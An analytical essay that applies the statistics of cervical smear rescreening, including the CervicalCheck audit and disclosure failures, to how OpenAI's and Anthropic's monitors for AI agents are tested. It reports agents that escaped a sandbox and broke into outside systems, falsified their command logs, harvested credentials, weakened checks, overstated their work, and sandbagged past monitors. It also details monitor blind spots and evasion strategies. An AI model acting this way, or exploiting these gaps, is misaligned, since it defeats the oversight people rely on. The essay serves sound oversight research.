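A second expert should promptly check the finding, since rereaders sometimes see abnormalities that aren't there. Experts can also disagree. CervicalCheck, Ireland's national screening programme, audited the earlier slides of women who had developed cervical cancer. In 2017, pathologists from its laboratories and outside reviewers re-examined 24 cases that already had a final audit diagnosis. *Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme* (Scally, 2018) reports that they disagreed with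 that diagnosis in 11 cases and could not reach a consensus on another.

In the Irish procedure, the original laboratory reread each slide first. If it confirmed its original result, an outside laboratory read the slide too. If it instead found a high-grade lesion, the review ended, so a slide wrongly called high-grade on rereading was not checked again.

### Hard cases and plain errors

Some programmes divide missed cases into those that most screeners would also have missed and those that most would have caught. The best way to tell them apart is to have several screeners read the slide without knowing that anything is unusual about it. If eight out of ten recognise the abnormality, the miss was a plain error, but if only three do, most colleagues would have made the same mistake. This is hard to arrange in a working laboratory. The Coombe hospital in Dublin tried to put audit slides into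 routine work, but acknowledged that staff might notice numbers out of sequence.

Moriarty (2012), in *For violations found in inspections, what are appropriate corrective actions?*, suggests a simpler method, in which the supervisor and medical director define a "sentinel miss" in advance as one that most cytotechnologists would easily have avoided. Hard slides often have recognisable features, such as very few abnormal cells, dense dark clusters, or abnormal cells outside the fields a machine selected.

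An obvious error by software may be more worrying than one by a person. A person may have been distracted for a moment, but software that clears an obviously abnormal slide will probably clear others that look like it.

### Looking for similar misses

Misses may cluster around one screener or pathologist, one period, or a few clinics with many high-risk patients. A laboratory can check by grouping its recent misses by each of these factors, and by stain and scanner if it uses a machine. It should expect some clusters by chance. If ten equally good screeners with equal workloads have ten misses between them, there is about a 13% chance that one of them has four or more.

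Moriarty calls rereading everything else the screener read that day "a nightmare and not likely to yield anything". Rowe and colleagues found about one missed high-grade lesion per 4,700 cleared slides, so a day's work of 100 slides would have about a 2% chance of containing another. Even for a screener who misses five times as many lesions, the chance would be only about 10%.

Moriarty instead proposes rereading more of the screener's new work, for example 25% instead of 10%, and comparing the results with the whole laboratory's. If there are further problems, the screener stops screening and completes a training module. When the screener returns, the laboratory rereads all of their slides for at least a month, and it may begin dismissal if significant misses continue. Moriarty leaves out cells of uncertain significance and disagreements about grade, because the purpose is to find people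 who overlook abnormal cells.

Sometimes a laboratory also has to recheck old slides. G2 Intelligence describes a US hospital that reportedly sent 500 slides to an outside laboratory after a woman with cervical cancer sued, alleging that it had misread her tests five years in a row. Her lawyer argued that this "can't be random". With a miss rate of 20% and independent errors, only about one in 3,100 women with a lesion would have five misses in a row. But the errors may not have been independent, since the same lesion can be hard to recognise every time. Rereading 500 slides could reveal a disastrous laboratory, but at the rate in CDC's example, rereaders would find only two or three missed cases on average.

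If a machine is at fault, the laboratory can stop it from clearing slides and have people read them all, which is equivalent to taking a screener off duty. If the machine had been clearing a quarter of the slides, people would then have a third more to read. The laboratory needs to know in advance who will read them. CDC advises health officials to keep a list of laboratories that could take on extra slides if one closes, and a laboratory could keep a similar list in case its machine has to stop clearing slides.

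### Setting the triggers in advance

A laboratory should decide what will trigger each step before it finds any misses. Otherwise it can explain each miss away as a hard case or bad luck. CervicalCheck had not specified what to do if its audit found missed abnormalities, and its staff were unsure whether these counted as incidents.

A workable rule compares the number of misses found with the number expected. Take a machine that clears 10,000 slides a month, of which staff reread a random 1,000. While the machine was known to be working well, they found an average of three confirmed misses a month. Using the Poisson distribution again, the laboratory can choose thresholds that it will rarely reach unless something has changed:

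| Confirmed misses in a month | Response | How often this happens by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Correct each case and check whether it was a plain error | 97% of months |
| 7 to 9 | Also look for clusters and reread 25% of next month's slides | About once in 31 months |
| 10 or more | Stop machine clearance and have people read every slide | About once in 75 years |

In a month when it rescreens 25% of cleared cases, the laboratory should expect to find 7.5 misses if nothing has changed. It stops machine clearance if it finds 13 or more. The chance of finding that many is about 4% if the machine still works normally and 73% if its misses have doubled.

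The rule is slow to detect moderate problems. If the miss rate doubles, each ordinary month has a 39% chance of bringing seven or more misses, so the laboratory would wait about two and a half months on average before widening its sample. If the rate triples, the chance is 79%. Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The laboratory must also recalculate the thresholds when it rereads a different number of slides, because rereading more slides usually finds more misses even when the miss rate hasn't changed.

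After a single missed high-grade lesion, a better response than stopping the machine is to test whether the miss was a plain error and, if it was, to search for slides that look similar. If high-grade misses were as common as in Rowe's laboratory, staff who reread 12,000 slides a year would find two or three of them annually with no change in the machine.

### What lookbacks find

Lookbacks, which US law requires after a serious diagnosis, find far more abnormalities than random rescreening. CDC lists several sets of results:

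| Slides reread | Number | Definite lesion | Definite lesion or uncertain cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 women with at least three negative smears before diagnosis | 123 | 22.7% | 52.7% |
| From women with only negative smears in the previous five years | 80 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| From women with a negative smear in the previous two years | 17 | 64.7% | 94.1% |

In random samples, rereaders generally find definite lesions on less than 1% of slides. At one teaching hospital, rereaders found abnormalities on 25.8% of lookback slides but on only 0.28% of a year's random and high-risk slides.

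Lookbacks find so many missed cases partly because they review slides from women who later became ill. In the earlier example, a laboratory had 500 missed cases among 98,000 cleared slides. If 10% of the women with missed cases received a serious diagnosis within five years, compared with 0.2% of the others, the lookback would cover 50 slides with missed cases and 195 without. Missed cases would then make up about 20% of the slides in the lookback, compared with about 0.5% of a random sample from the same laboratory.

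The laboratory can't calculate its miss rate from the 20%. It would have to know how often missed lesions progress to serious disease, how often they disappear, and how often serious disease develops after a smear that was truly normal.

Lookback readers also know that the slides come from women with serious disease. Scally quotes British guidance that this knowledge makes them more vigilant and more likely to report abnormalities. A different reading on review therefore does not prove that the first screener should have seen the abnormality. Mixing in ordinary slides, as the Polish audit did, is a good way to measure this bias.

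Another approach is to compare lookbacks that have the same bias. After the CervicalCheck audit became public, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) had experts reread Irish slides. Ireland's health minister told parliament that the results closely resembled those of a larger English audit (Oireachtas, 2019). The experts confirmed 55.1% of the Irish negatives, and the English reviewers confirmed 51% of theirs. Despite the similar totals, the experts called 30% of the Irish negatives high-grade, compared with just under 20% in England. This difference could come from either the original screening or the reviewers.

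Lookbacks are most useful for showing what kinds of mistakes people make. In 2015, CervicalCheck noticed several patterns in slides read by Quest Diagnostics, an American company. Outside reviewers often said that screeners had misinterpreted abnormal cells, and slides with few cells were often among those missed, which suggested a topic for training. Quest replied in detail only a year later, and suggested that knowing about the cancers may have influenced the reviewers. Scally found that nobody did enough to establish whether the problem was real. A blinded rereading that mixed these slides with ordinary ones could have helped settle the question.

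### Rereading slides or retesting women

When a laboratory has performed badly for a long time, health officials can have its old slides reread or invite the women for new smears. The working group behind CDC's 1997 report preferred new smears because they show a woman's current condition, including lesions that have developed since her last test, and many of the women will soon be due for a test anyway. The main weakness of new smears is that some women won't come. Officials also have to decide who pays and how to reach women who have moved or don't follow the mainstream media.

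The group thought that rereading could help identify which screeners or clinics had a problem, but that rereading everything was rarely productive. Its example was Newport Hospital in Rhode Island, where the original reports were right for 99.4% of almost 30,000 slides. CDC's table has better evidence on the miss rate, in its entries for a community hospital. CDC credits those entries to S. E. Wang, who wrote about the Newport case. Rereaders found definite lesions on 0.48% of 19,623 random and consecutive smears, and Wang put the miss rate for one year's smears below 12.5%. If the rereaders were reasonably sensitive, the true rate was below the 20% at which CDC suggests an investigation.

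The same entries show that judging a laboratory by a mixture of random and lookback slides can be misleading. In a mixed sample of about 200 slides, 3.4% had definite lesions. At that rate, 30,000 slides would include about 1,000 missed lesions, but the larger sample suggests about 140.

A recent review in Northern Ireland combined rereading with retesting. In July 2022, senior laboratory staff at the Southern Health and Social Care Trust raised concerns about cervical screening there (Southern Trust, *Supporting Documents*). The Royal College of Pathologists then found that some screeners had persistently underperformed and that managers had not dealt with this adequately for years (BBC, *Eight women developed cancer after smear test misread, says report*). The trust offered a review to 17,425 women screened between 2008 and 2021. Other trusts' laboratories reread the slides to avoid a conflict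 of interest (Southern Trust, *Cervical Cytology Review Update*, 2024).

The Southern Trust's *Cervical Cytology Review* (2024) found that the original result was unchanged for 96% of the women whose slides laboratories reread. That compares poorly with normal rereading, which finds no definite lesion on more than 99% of negative slides, though some of the changed results may have been minor. Doctors invited 64 women for further examination, and 11 needed treatment. The review left out women who already had cancer. A separate audit covered 12 women with cancer whose last smear had been read by one of the screeners under review, and it raised concerns about the original result in eight cases. The trust said it could not conclude that missed abnormalities had caused the cancers.

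### How CervicalCheck withheld its findings

CervicalCheck set up its audit to help laboratories learn, and did not at first plan to tell the women the results. In 2016 it began writing to their doctors about cases in which a different reading would probably have changed the woman's care. It told doctors to follow local hospital guidelines "if open disclosure is indicated", although the open disclosure policy was national and hospitals were not expected to have their own. The national policy was also contradictory, because it required that patients be informed when something went wrong but let doctors decide not to tell them.

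Most of the letters went to colposcopists, the doctors who examine women after an abnormal smear. They had not helped design the audit, and many thought that CervicalCheck should tell the women itself. Nobody monitored whether the doctors told them. If a woman had died, CervicalCheck wanted only a note in her file.

Scally obtained information on 204 women whose hospital doctors had received letters. The doctors had told 43 of the women or their relatives. They had recorded a reason for not telling the other 161 in only 13 cases.

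The affair became public in 2018 when Vicky Phelan, who had cervical cancer, went to court and refused to accept a confidentiality agreement. Health officials then ordered hospitals to tell everyone affected. The meetings were hurried and many went badly. At least three took place in the room where the woman had first learned that she had cancer. Women told Scally that they had lost confidence in their doctors and were angry that nobody had let them decide whether they wanted the information.

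Scally was satisfied with quality management at the laboratories then in use, but found the audit data too poor to judge the audit's overall results. The clearest failure was in how CervicalCheck and the doctors handled the findings. Scally recommended that audits continue and that the law require health professionals and their organisations to be open with patients.

### Lawsuits and the case for disclosure

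Critics of disclosure argue that it turns a review meant for learning into evidence for lawsuits. *Interval Cancer Report CervicalCheck* (2020), by an expert group that Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) convened, warned that growing numbers of claims could drive away staff and cause the screening programme to collapse. Reviewers who know that a woman has cancer disagree with the original reading for 30–55% of slides, so even a good laboratory will produce many apparent errors. The group found that most of the programmes it surveyed abroad do not disclose audit results to patients, and that some are legally protected from having to.

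Claims over CervicalCheck cost the Irish state nearly €19 million, including €6.6 million in damages (*CervicalCheck claims cost State nearly €19m*, The Irish Times, 2026). But these claims came after results had been withheld for years, so they are weak evidence of what prompt disclosure would have cost. One woman told Scally that she would probably have accepted that cytology is far from perfect if she had received her results in 2016. She was angry because she first learned of the audit from the media.

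Openness doesn't prevent lawsuits either. The RCOG experts reread slides only when the women or their relatives had agreed. They found missed opportunities to prevent cancer or diagnose it earlier in 159 of 1,034 women with cancer, as The Journal reported. They concluded that the programme was performing well, but more claims followed.

Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to keep a patient's results from her. Scally cites one study in which every patient wanted to hear about harmful errors, and another in which fewer than half of women with cervical cancer seemed to want to know how it had developed despite screening. The second result is a reason to ask each woman what she wants to know rather than decide for her.

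The expert group proposed separating the two purposes of an audit. Laboratories would learn from blinded, anonymous rereadings, or from confidential ones if parliament passed a law to protect them. Any woman with cervical cancer could also request a review of her own slides and receive the full findings. The *Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023* (Law Reform Commission, 2023) has since given patients in Ireland the legal right to request a review of their screening results. *Understanding Part 5 of the Patient Safety Act 2023* (Smith, 2024) explains that the screening service tells people about this right when it invites them, and shares the findings at a meeting and in writing.

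Anonymous rereading can be reasonable when the women already know they have cancer, because a new reading of an old slide rarely changes their treatment. It would be indefensible in random rescreening, because a woman whose missed lesion is found probably doesn't know she has it, and her doctors may still be able to treat it before it becomes cancer.

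## What monitors of AI agents clear, and how they are tested

At OpenAI and Anthropic, monitors read the transcripts of AI agents' work, and people read a small number of those the monitors flag. In its 2026 review, GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring. The two companies have said a good deal about which transcripts their monitors cover and how often the monitors recognise test cases, but much less about the transcripts the monitors clear.

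### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring agents that write and run code for the company's own staff. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did during a task, along with its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The monitor rates the severity of anything suspicious, and the more serious cases go to people within 30 minutes.

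OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the remainder came from custom-built or local set-ups.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of transcripts in five months. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 reached the moderate level and went to the company's safety and security teams. Staff had staged many of these as tests. The genuine cases mostly involved agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, for example by trying to upload files to the public internet.

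Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these counts. Suppose the monitor cleared 20 million transcripts and 500 of its alerts were genuine. If one in 100,000 cleared transcripts was a missed case, the monitor missed 200 cases, and its miss rate was 200/700, or 29%. If one in 10,000 was a missed case, the monitor missed 2,000, and its miss rate was 80%. In both cases, at least 99.99% of the cleared transcripts would be harmless.

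### Anthropic's sampled monitoring

Anthropic's monitors read a smaller share of its agents' work. In a risk update from April 2026, Anthropic describes two of them. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its chain of thought. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and the earlier steps of the task. How much they read depends on the software through which staff run the agent:

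| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only the agent's output | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent software | All outputs with a chain of thought | 25% of exchanges in which the agent took an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with a chain of thought | 0.2% |
| Everything else | None | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. The rates were the same in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document.

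At the 25% rate, the second monitor can have a better than 25% chance of seeing a harmful action, because the action stays visible in the prompts of later steps. If the agent takes nine more actions, the harmful one appears in ten exchanges, and the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the harmful action is the agent's last, the chance is 25%. At the 0.2% rate, the chance is only 18% even when the action appears in a hundred exchanges.

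Flagged exchanges then pass through another automated stage, which discards about 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. This filtering can lose real cases. The model Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the later stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it filed a slide as negative after a cytotechnologist had marked abnormal cells on it.

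### Work that no monitor reads

A coverage figure applies only to the kind of work it measures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on those tests. The 99.9% figure was for internal coding traffic, so it could be accurate and still exclude this incident. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tests and training in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

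Anthropic's monitoring has had similar gaps. In spring 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in it. Charnock and colleagues report that the researcher found the monitors missed all calls by subagents (agents started by another agent). Anthropic fixed the fault within a day.

Another gap came to light only because an agent caused damage. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to rud.is, the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The Polish audit of old smears had the same problem where laboratories had already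 destroyed the slides.

The largest gap in monitoring was in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began searching for break-ins in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three in 141,006 test runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others.

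As described earlier, the first search left out transcripts that belonged in it, and it missed at least one more case. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had harvested credentials from outside systems in January. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

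Anthropic's August risk report gives monitoring as one reason to think the company would notice severe misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic didn't notice three real break-ins until another company's incident led it to look. The objection is fair for tests, where monitoring was limited, but weaker for ordinary coding work, where Anthropic's first monitor reads nearly everything the common agent software produces. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

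Even a monitored transcript can be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of the commands they ran. A second reader may find nothing wrong with such a transcript, just as a rescreener finds nothing on a slide that contains none of the lesion's cells.

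### Whether people read cleared transcripts

No AI company appears to have reported that people read a random sample of the transcripts its monitors cleared. At OpenAI, people review cases that the monitor has escalated. At Anthropic, researchers read the 50 or so transcripts each week that the pipeline ranks as most concerning. Anthropic also sampled transcripts from its tests, but used software to read them.

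The closest example of people rereading transcripts at random followed a fault in a different safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content were off for contractors who rated its models' answers. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety-test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

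The 30 transcripts were a random sample of flagged cases, so they can help estimate how often the model raised false alarms, but not how many dangerous conversations it missed among the millions it passed.

A company may read cleared transcripts without saying so, and Anthropic has withheld parts of its description so that future models do not learn the monitoring's weaknesses from their training data. But outside experts have not asked for checks of cleared transcripts either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that independent assessors of agent monitoring review a sample of flagged transcripts to count false alarms, test the monitors with attacks and see which activity the monitors covered. GovAI's recommendations also concern coverage and test cases.

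### Tests with synthetic transcripts

Both companies test their monitors mainly with synthetic transcripts, which staff or AI models write or stage so that they contain the kind of harmful action a rogue agent might take. These are the main results that Anthropic published in April for the monitor that also reads prompts, in the version then in use:

| Test material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
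| Transcripts that people produced in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| A harder set of 20 test cases | 87% |
| The same 20 after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The same 20 with 200,000 tokens of harmless work before and after | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 200,000 tokens would fill a long book. The fall from 87% to 32% resembles what happens when a slide contains only a few abnormal cells. Anthropic considers the last version of the test unrepresentative because in practice the monitor runs many times on a long transcript rather than once at the end.

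A monitor can perform well on average and still miss nearly every attack of one kind. The METR staff member tried ten strategies of moderate difficulty, and the monitor mostly handled seven or eight of them. It caught almost none of the attacks that used the staff member's best strategy. A company that knew only the average would underestimate how many attacks its monitor misses if real agents started using that strategy.

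Synthetic transcripts serve the same purpose as seeded slides, but they measure sensitivity less reliably because they are guesses at how a dangerous agent would behave, while seeded slides come from women who really had abnormal cells. OpenAI's monitor has never given its top severity rating to a real transcript, so there is no real example at that level to compare the guesses with. In Anthropic's results, the monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour but missed two of seven real ones. Seven cases are too few to prove a difference, since the 95% interval for five out of seven runs from 29% to 96%. But the difference is in the direction that experience with slides would suggest, because the test cases people think of tend to be easier.

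GovAI argues that the results of such tests mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. It also notes that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a person.

Anthropic has published one small test of a later step, in which it placed the five transcripts from its internal exercise among a day's ordinary traffic. The second stage passed on four of them. This is the closest either company has come to seeding in the laboratory sense, because the cases went through the system alongside real work. With only five cases, though, the true proportion passed on could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run this test for the monitor that reads only outputs, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how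 many real cases the new version misses.

Human reviewers are the last step, and they make mistakes too. Anthropic also has monitors that flag faulty training tasks, because a model can learn to cheat from them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so models kept training on the faulty tasks for longer than they should have.

GovAI recommends that companies publish:

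- the share of agents' work that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks as similar as possible to what a real attack might look like.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks the whole system catches. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' work, 80% of synthetic attacks reach a person and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the system catches about 68% of attacks (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Publishing only a 95% success rate for the monitor would make the system look much better. The estimate is right only if agents misbehave as often in monitored work as elsewhere and synthetic attacks are as hard to recognise as real ones.

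### Comparison with employees' reports

OpenAI's other main piece of evidence is that its monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and some that they had not. GovAI objects that employees may report only obvious cases. Suppose, for example, that agents misbehave in 100 transcripts, obviously in 40 and subtly in 60. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and 15 subtle ones. It has then flagged every case that employees reported and 35 that they did not, but it has missed 45 of the 100.

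This is the overlap method from the earlier discussion of second readers, with employees and the monitor as the two readers. Because the monitor also flagged every case that employees reported, the formula estimates that both missed zero cases. The method fails here because the same cases are easy for both to catch.

The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, even if those incidents were typical of all misbehaviour.

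Employee reports are more like cancers found after a negative smear than like a random sample, because they come from problems visible enough for somebody to notice. Each report deserves investigation, and one about work the monitor had cleared would be valuable. But if nobody has reason to look at an agent's work again, nobody will report it, however bad it is.

### How often agents misbehave

The number of transcripts people would have to read depends on how common misbehaviour is, and published rates differ enormously. In one 2026 study, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from a public collection and their own work, for cases where an agent had weakened a check on its work without the user's permission. They called this "monitor evasion", although the checks were mostly tests and code reviews. In one severe case, an agent switched off a rule requiring someone to approve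 its code, added the code to the main version of the program and switched the rule back on.

They found severe cases in 1.9% of the public sessions. In 1.8% of those sessions, the agent had seriously overstated what it had done, for example by claiming an approval that nobody had given.

An AI model read the sessions in this study too. The researchers gave it detailed instructions, compared an early version with a small set of sessions that people had labelled, and had a second model argue against every severe finding. They mainly tried to avoid false alarms, so the true rates may be higher. They also found it hard to detect what agents had left undone. But almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user, whose instructions contained many explicit review rules for an agent to break, so the 1.9% depends heavily on how one person works.

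Other figures come from the companies' monitoring and from tests:

| Setting | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public coding sessions | Severe weakening of checks | 1.9% of sessions |
| Public coding sessions | Severe overstatement of what the agent had done | 1.8% of sessions |
| Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview | Getting round restrictions | Under 0.01% of outputs |
| Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview | Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of outputs |
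| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, first search | Break-ins to outside systems | 3 of 141,006 runs |
| One UK cybersecurity test with safeguards removed | Unauthorised action against real targets | 10 of 122 runs |

The two rates for Mythos Preview come from hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's published assessment of the model. The last row comes from a rud.is report on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 with internet access deliberately allowed.

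The rates vary partly because they are measured in different units. A coding session can contain a hundred or more outputs. If agents get around restrictions in 0.01% of outputs, and at most once per session, then about 1% of hundred-output sessions contain a case. That is not far from the rate in the public collection, though the definitions differ.

The rates for Mythos Preview also include only what the monitoring found, like a laboratory's count of abnormal slides before any rescreening. A monitor that missed more would make the agents look better behaved.

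Measured rates of misbehaviour depend even more on the setting than on the unit. Agents took unauthorised action in 8% of runs of the UK test and broke into outside systems in about one in 47,000 of Anthropic's runs. A single figure for how often agents misbehave would be as uninformative as an average of the abnormal slide rates at a cancer clinic and a student health service.

### Where the comparison with Pap smears breaks down

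Unlike a lesion, which does not change with the machine used to screen it, an AI agent might behave differently if it knew or guessed what the monitor was designed to detect. Anthropic argued in April that its models were unlikely to exploit the gaps in its monitoring unless somebody described the gaps to them, so it treated the gaps as a fixed reduction in the share of cases its monitors would catch. If that is right, the arithmetic from Pap smears carries over well. If agents instead misbehaved when they expected to go unnoticed, misses would be concentrated where the monitors were weakest, and last month's miss rate would be a poor guide to the next month's.

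The assumption was already open to question. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

Later evidence makes it harder to rely on a model's chain of thought. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's model Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one. When told to, it can deliberately do badly on a test in ways that escape even monitors designed to detect this. Monitors depend heavily on visible reasoning. METR found that they caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they had access to the agent's reasoning and 52% when they didn't.

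If agents stop writing down their reasons, human reviewers will lose the same information as the monitor. Both might then wrongly clear the same transcripts, as two readers can with a slide that is hard for everyone, and their agreement would make the monitor look better than it is.

Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's August risk report argues that such suspicions only partly undermine its assessments of its models, while thezvi thinks they could undermine the assessments much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. The problem weakens any estimate of misbehaviour that comes from staged situations. It affects transcripts of ordinary work less, and it does not affect synthetic transcripts written by a person.

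Copies of an AI agent share the same weaknesses and can influence one another, whereas Pap smears come from different women and one woman's lesion does not cause another's. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found in August that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

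Random reading is more likely to find a large joint action than a solitary one. If people read a random 1% of transcripts, they would almost certainly draw at least one from a joint action that produced 700, but would have a 99% chance of missing the single transcript of an agent acting alone. The reader may still see only one agent's contribution, such as passing on a file, and fail to recognise it as part of an attack. The monthly count of misses would also be erratic, because a company could find nothing for a year and then hundreds of bad transcripts from one incident. A run of clean transcripts would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of clean slides.

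Agents and monitors may also share weaknesses, because companies often build both from similar models. OpenAI partly addresses this by running several monitors on each transcript, including older models.

Software can reread transcripts in bulk, whereas no laboratory could reread 481 million slides. How well software does this is less certain. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research used AI models to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. According to MINT Research, the models repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Several major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

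What counts as abnormal is also less clear for AI agents. Pathologists disagree about borderline cells, but a biopsy can often settle whether a woman has a lesion. Anthropic defines the computation inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Under this definition, which thezvi quotes, misalignment "need not be observable". No reader of a transcript could apply the definition directly, and no equivalent of a biopsy yet exists.

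Thezvi likes the definition but points out that breaking a rule is sometimes justified. The definition also leaves out honest mistakes, which can do as much damage as bad intentions. The agent that deleted other people's jobs probably made such a mistake. Two careful readers could agree on everything that happened in that transcript and still disagree on whether the monitor should have flagged it. A company can make its readers more consistent by having them judge actions and consequences instead of motives, as the study of coding sessions partly did, but it would then be measuring something narrower than misalignment.

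The last difference is that the agent has already acted when a monitor reads the transcript. Staff can sometimes undo the damage by restoring deleted files or withdrawing faulty code, but not if the agent has used stolen credentials. After the July incidents, Anthropic added a second kind of check to its own high-risk tests and training. This check examines each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent appears to be trying to escape, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

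## Designing a rescreening programme for cleared agent transcripts

A company that runs AI agents has far more cleared transcripts than its staff can read, so it has to choose which ones to read and what it wants to learn from them. This section illustrates one design with invented numbers. In one month, a monitor clears 1,000,000 transcripts, and 20 of them are bad, meaning they record something people should have investigated. Staff can read 2,000 of the cleared transcripts. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume at first that they recognise every bad one they read.

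Reading 2,000 transcripts a month would be far more than companies are known to do now. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, which is at most one in a million. In the illustration, staff read one cleared transcript in 500.

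### Reading at random

In a uniform random sample of 2,000, each transcript has a 0.2% chance of selection, so staff would find an average of 0.04 bad transcripts a month, or about one every two years.

If a month's rescreening of 2,000 cleared transcripts finds no bad ones, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 1,500 of the million cleared transcripts are bad, by the rule of three (3/2,000 × 1,000,000). Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 80 bad transcripts that month and missed 20. Its true miss rate is 20% (20/100), but the company could say only that the rate is below about 95% (1,500/1,580).

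Twelve clean months would lower the limit to about 125 bad transcripts a month, provided neither the agents nor the monitor changed during the year. Staff would have to read about 139,000 transcripts in a single month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

The sample can still reveal very large failures. If a software fault caused the monitor to clear 5,000 bad transcripts, staff would find about ten of them.

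### Reading the most suspicious transcripts

Many monitors score each transcript, and the company can use these scores to choose which cleared transcripts to reread. Suppose the 10,000 cleared transcripts with the highest scores contain ten of the bad ones, and the other 990,000 contain the other ten. If staff read 1,000 random transcripts from each group, they find on average one bad transcript in the high-scoring group and 0.01 in the rest. Their chance of finding at least one is about 65%, compared with 4% for the uniform sample.

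In exchange, the company learns less about the low-scoring transcripts. If staff find nothing among the 1,000 they read from that group, up to about 2,970 of the 990,000 could be bad. Other ways of dividing the readings give these results:

| High-scoring transcripts read | Others read | Bad transcripts found on average | Upper limit for the others if staff find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (uniform sample) | 1,980 | 0.04 | 1,500 |
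| 500 | 1,500 | 0.52 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 2,970 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.51 | 5,940 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 1.90 | 29,700 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2.00 | No limit |

Every 100 readings moved to the high-scoring group add about 0.1 finds. The limit rises slowly at first and then very fast, so it is reasonable to move half the readings but not 1,900 of the 2,000. Both 1,500 and 2,970 are far from the true number, so the company loses little by accepting the higher limit and gains a real case to investigate in most months.

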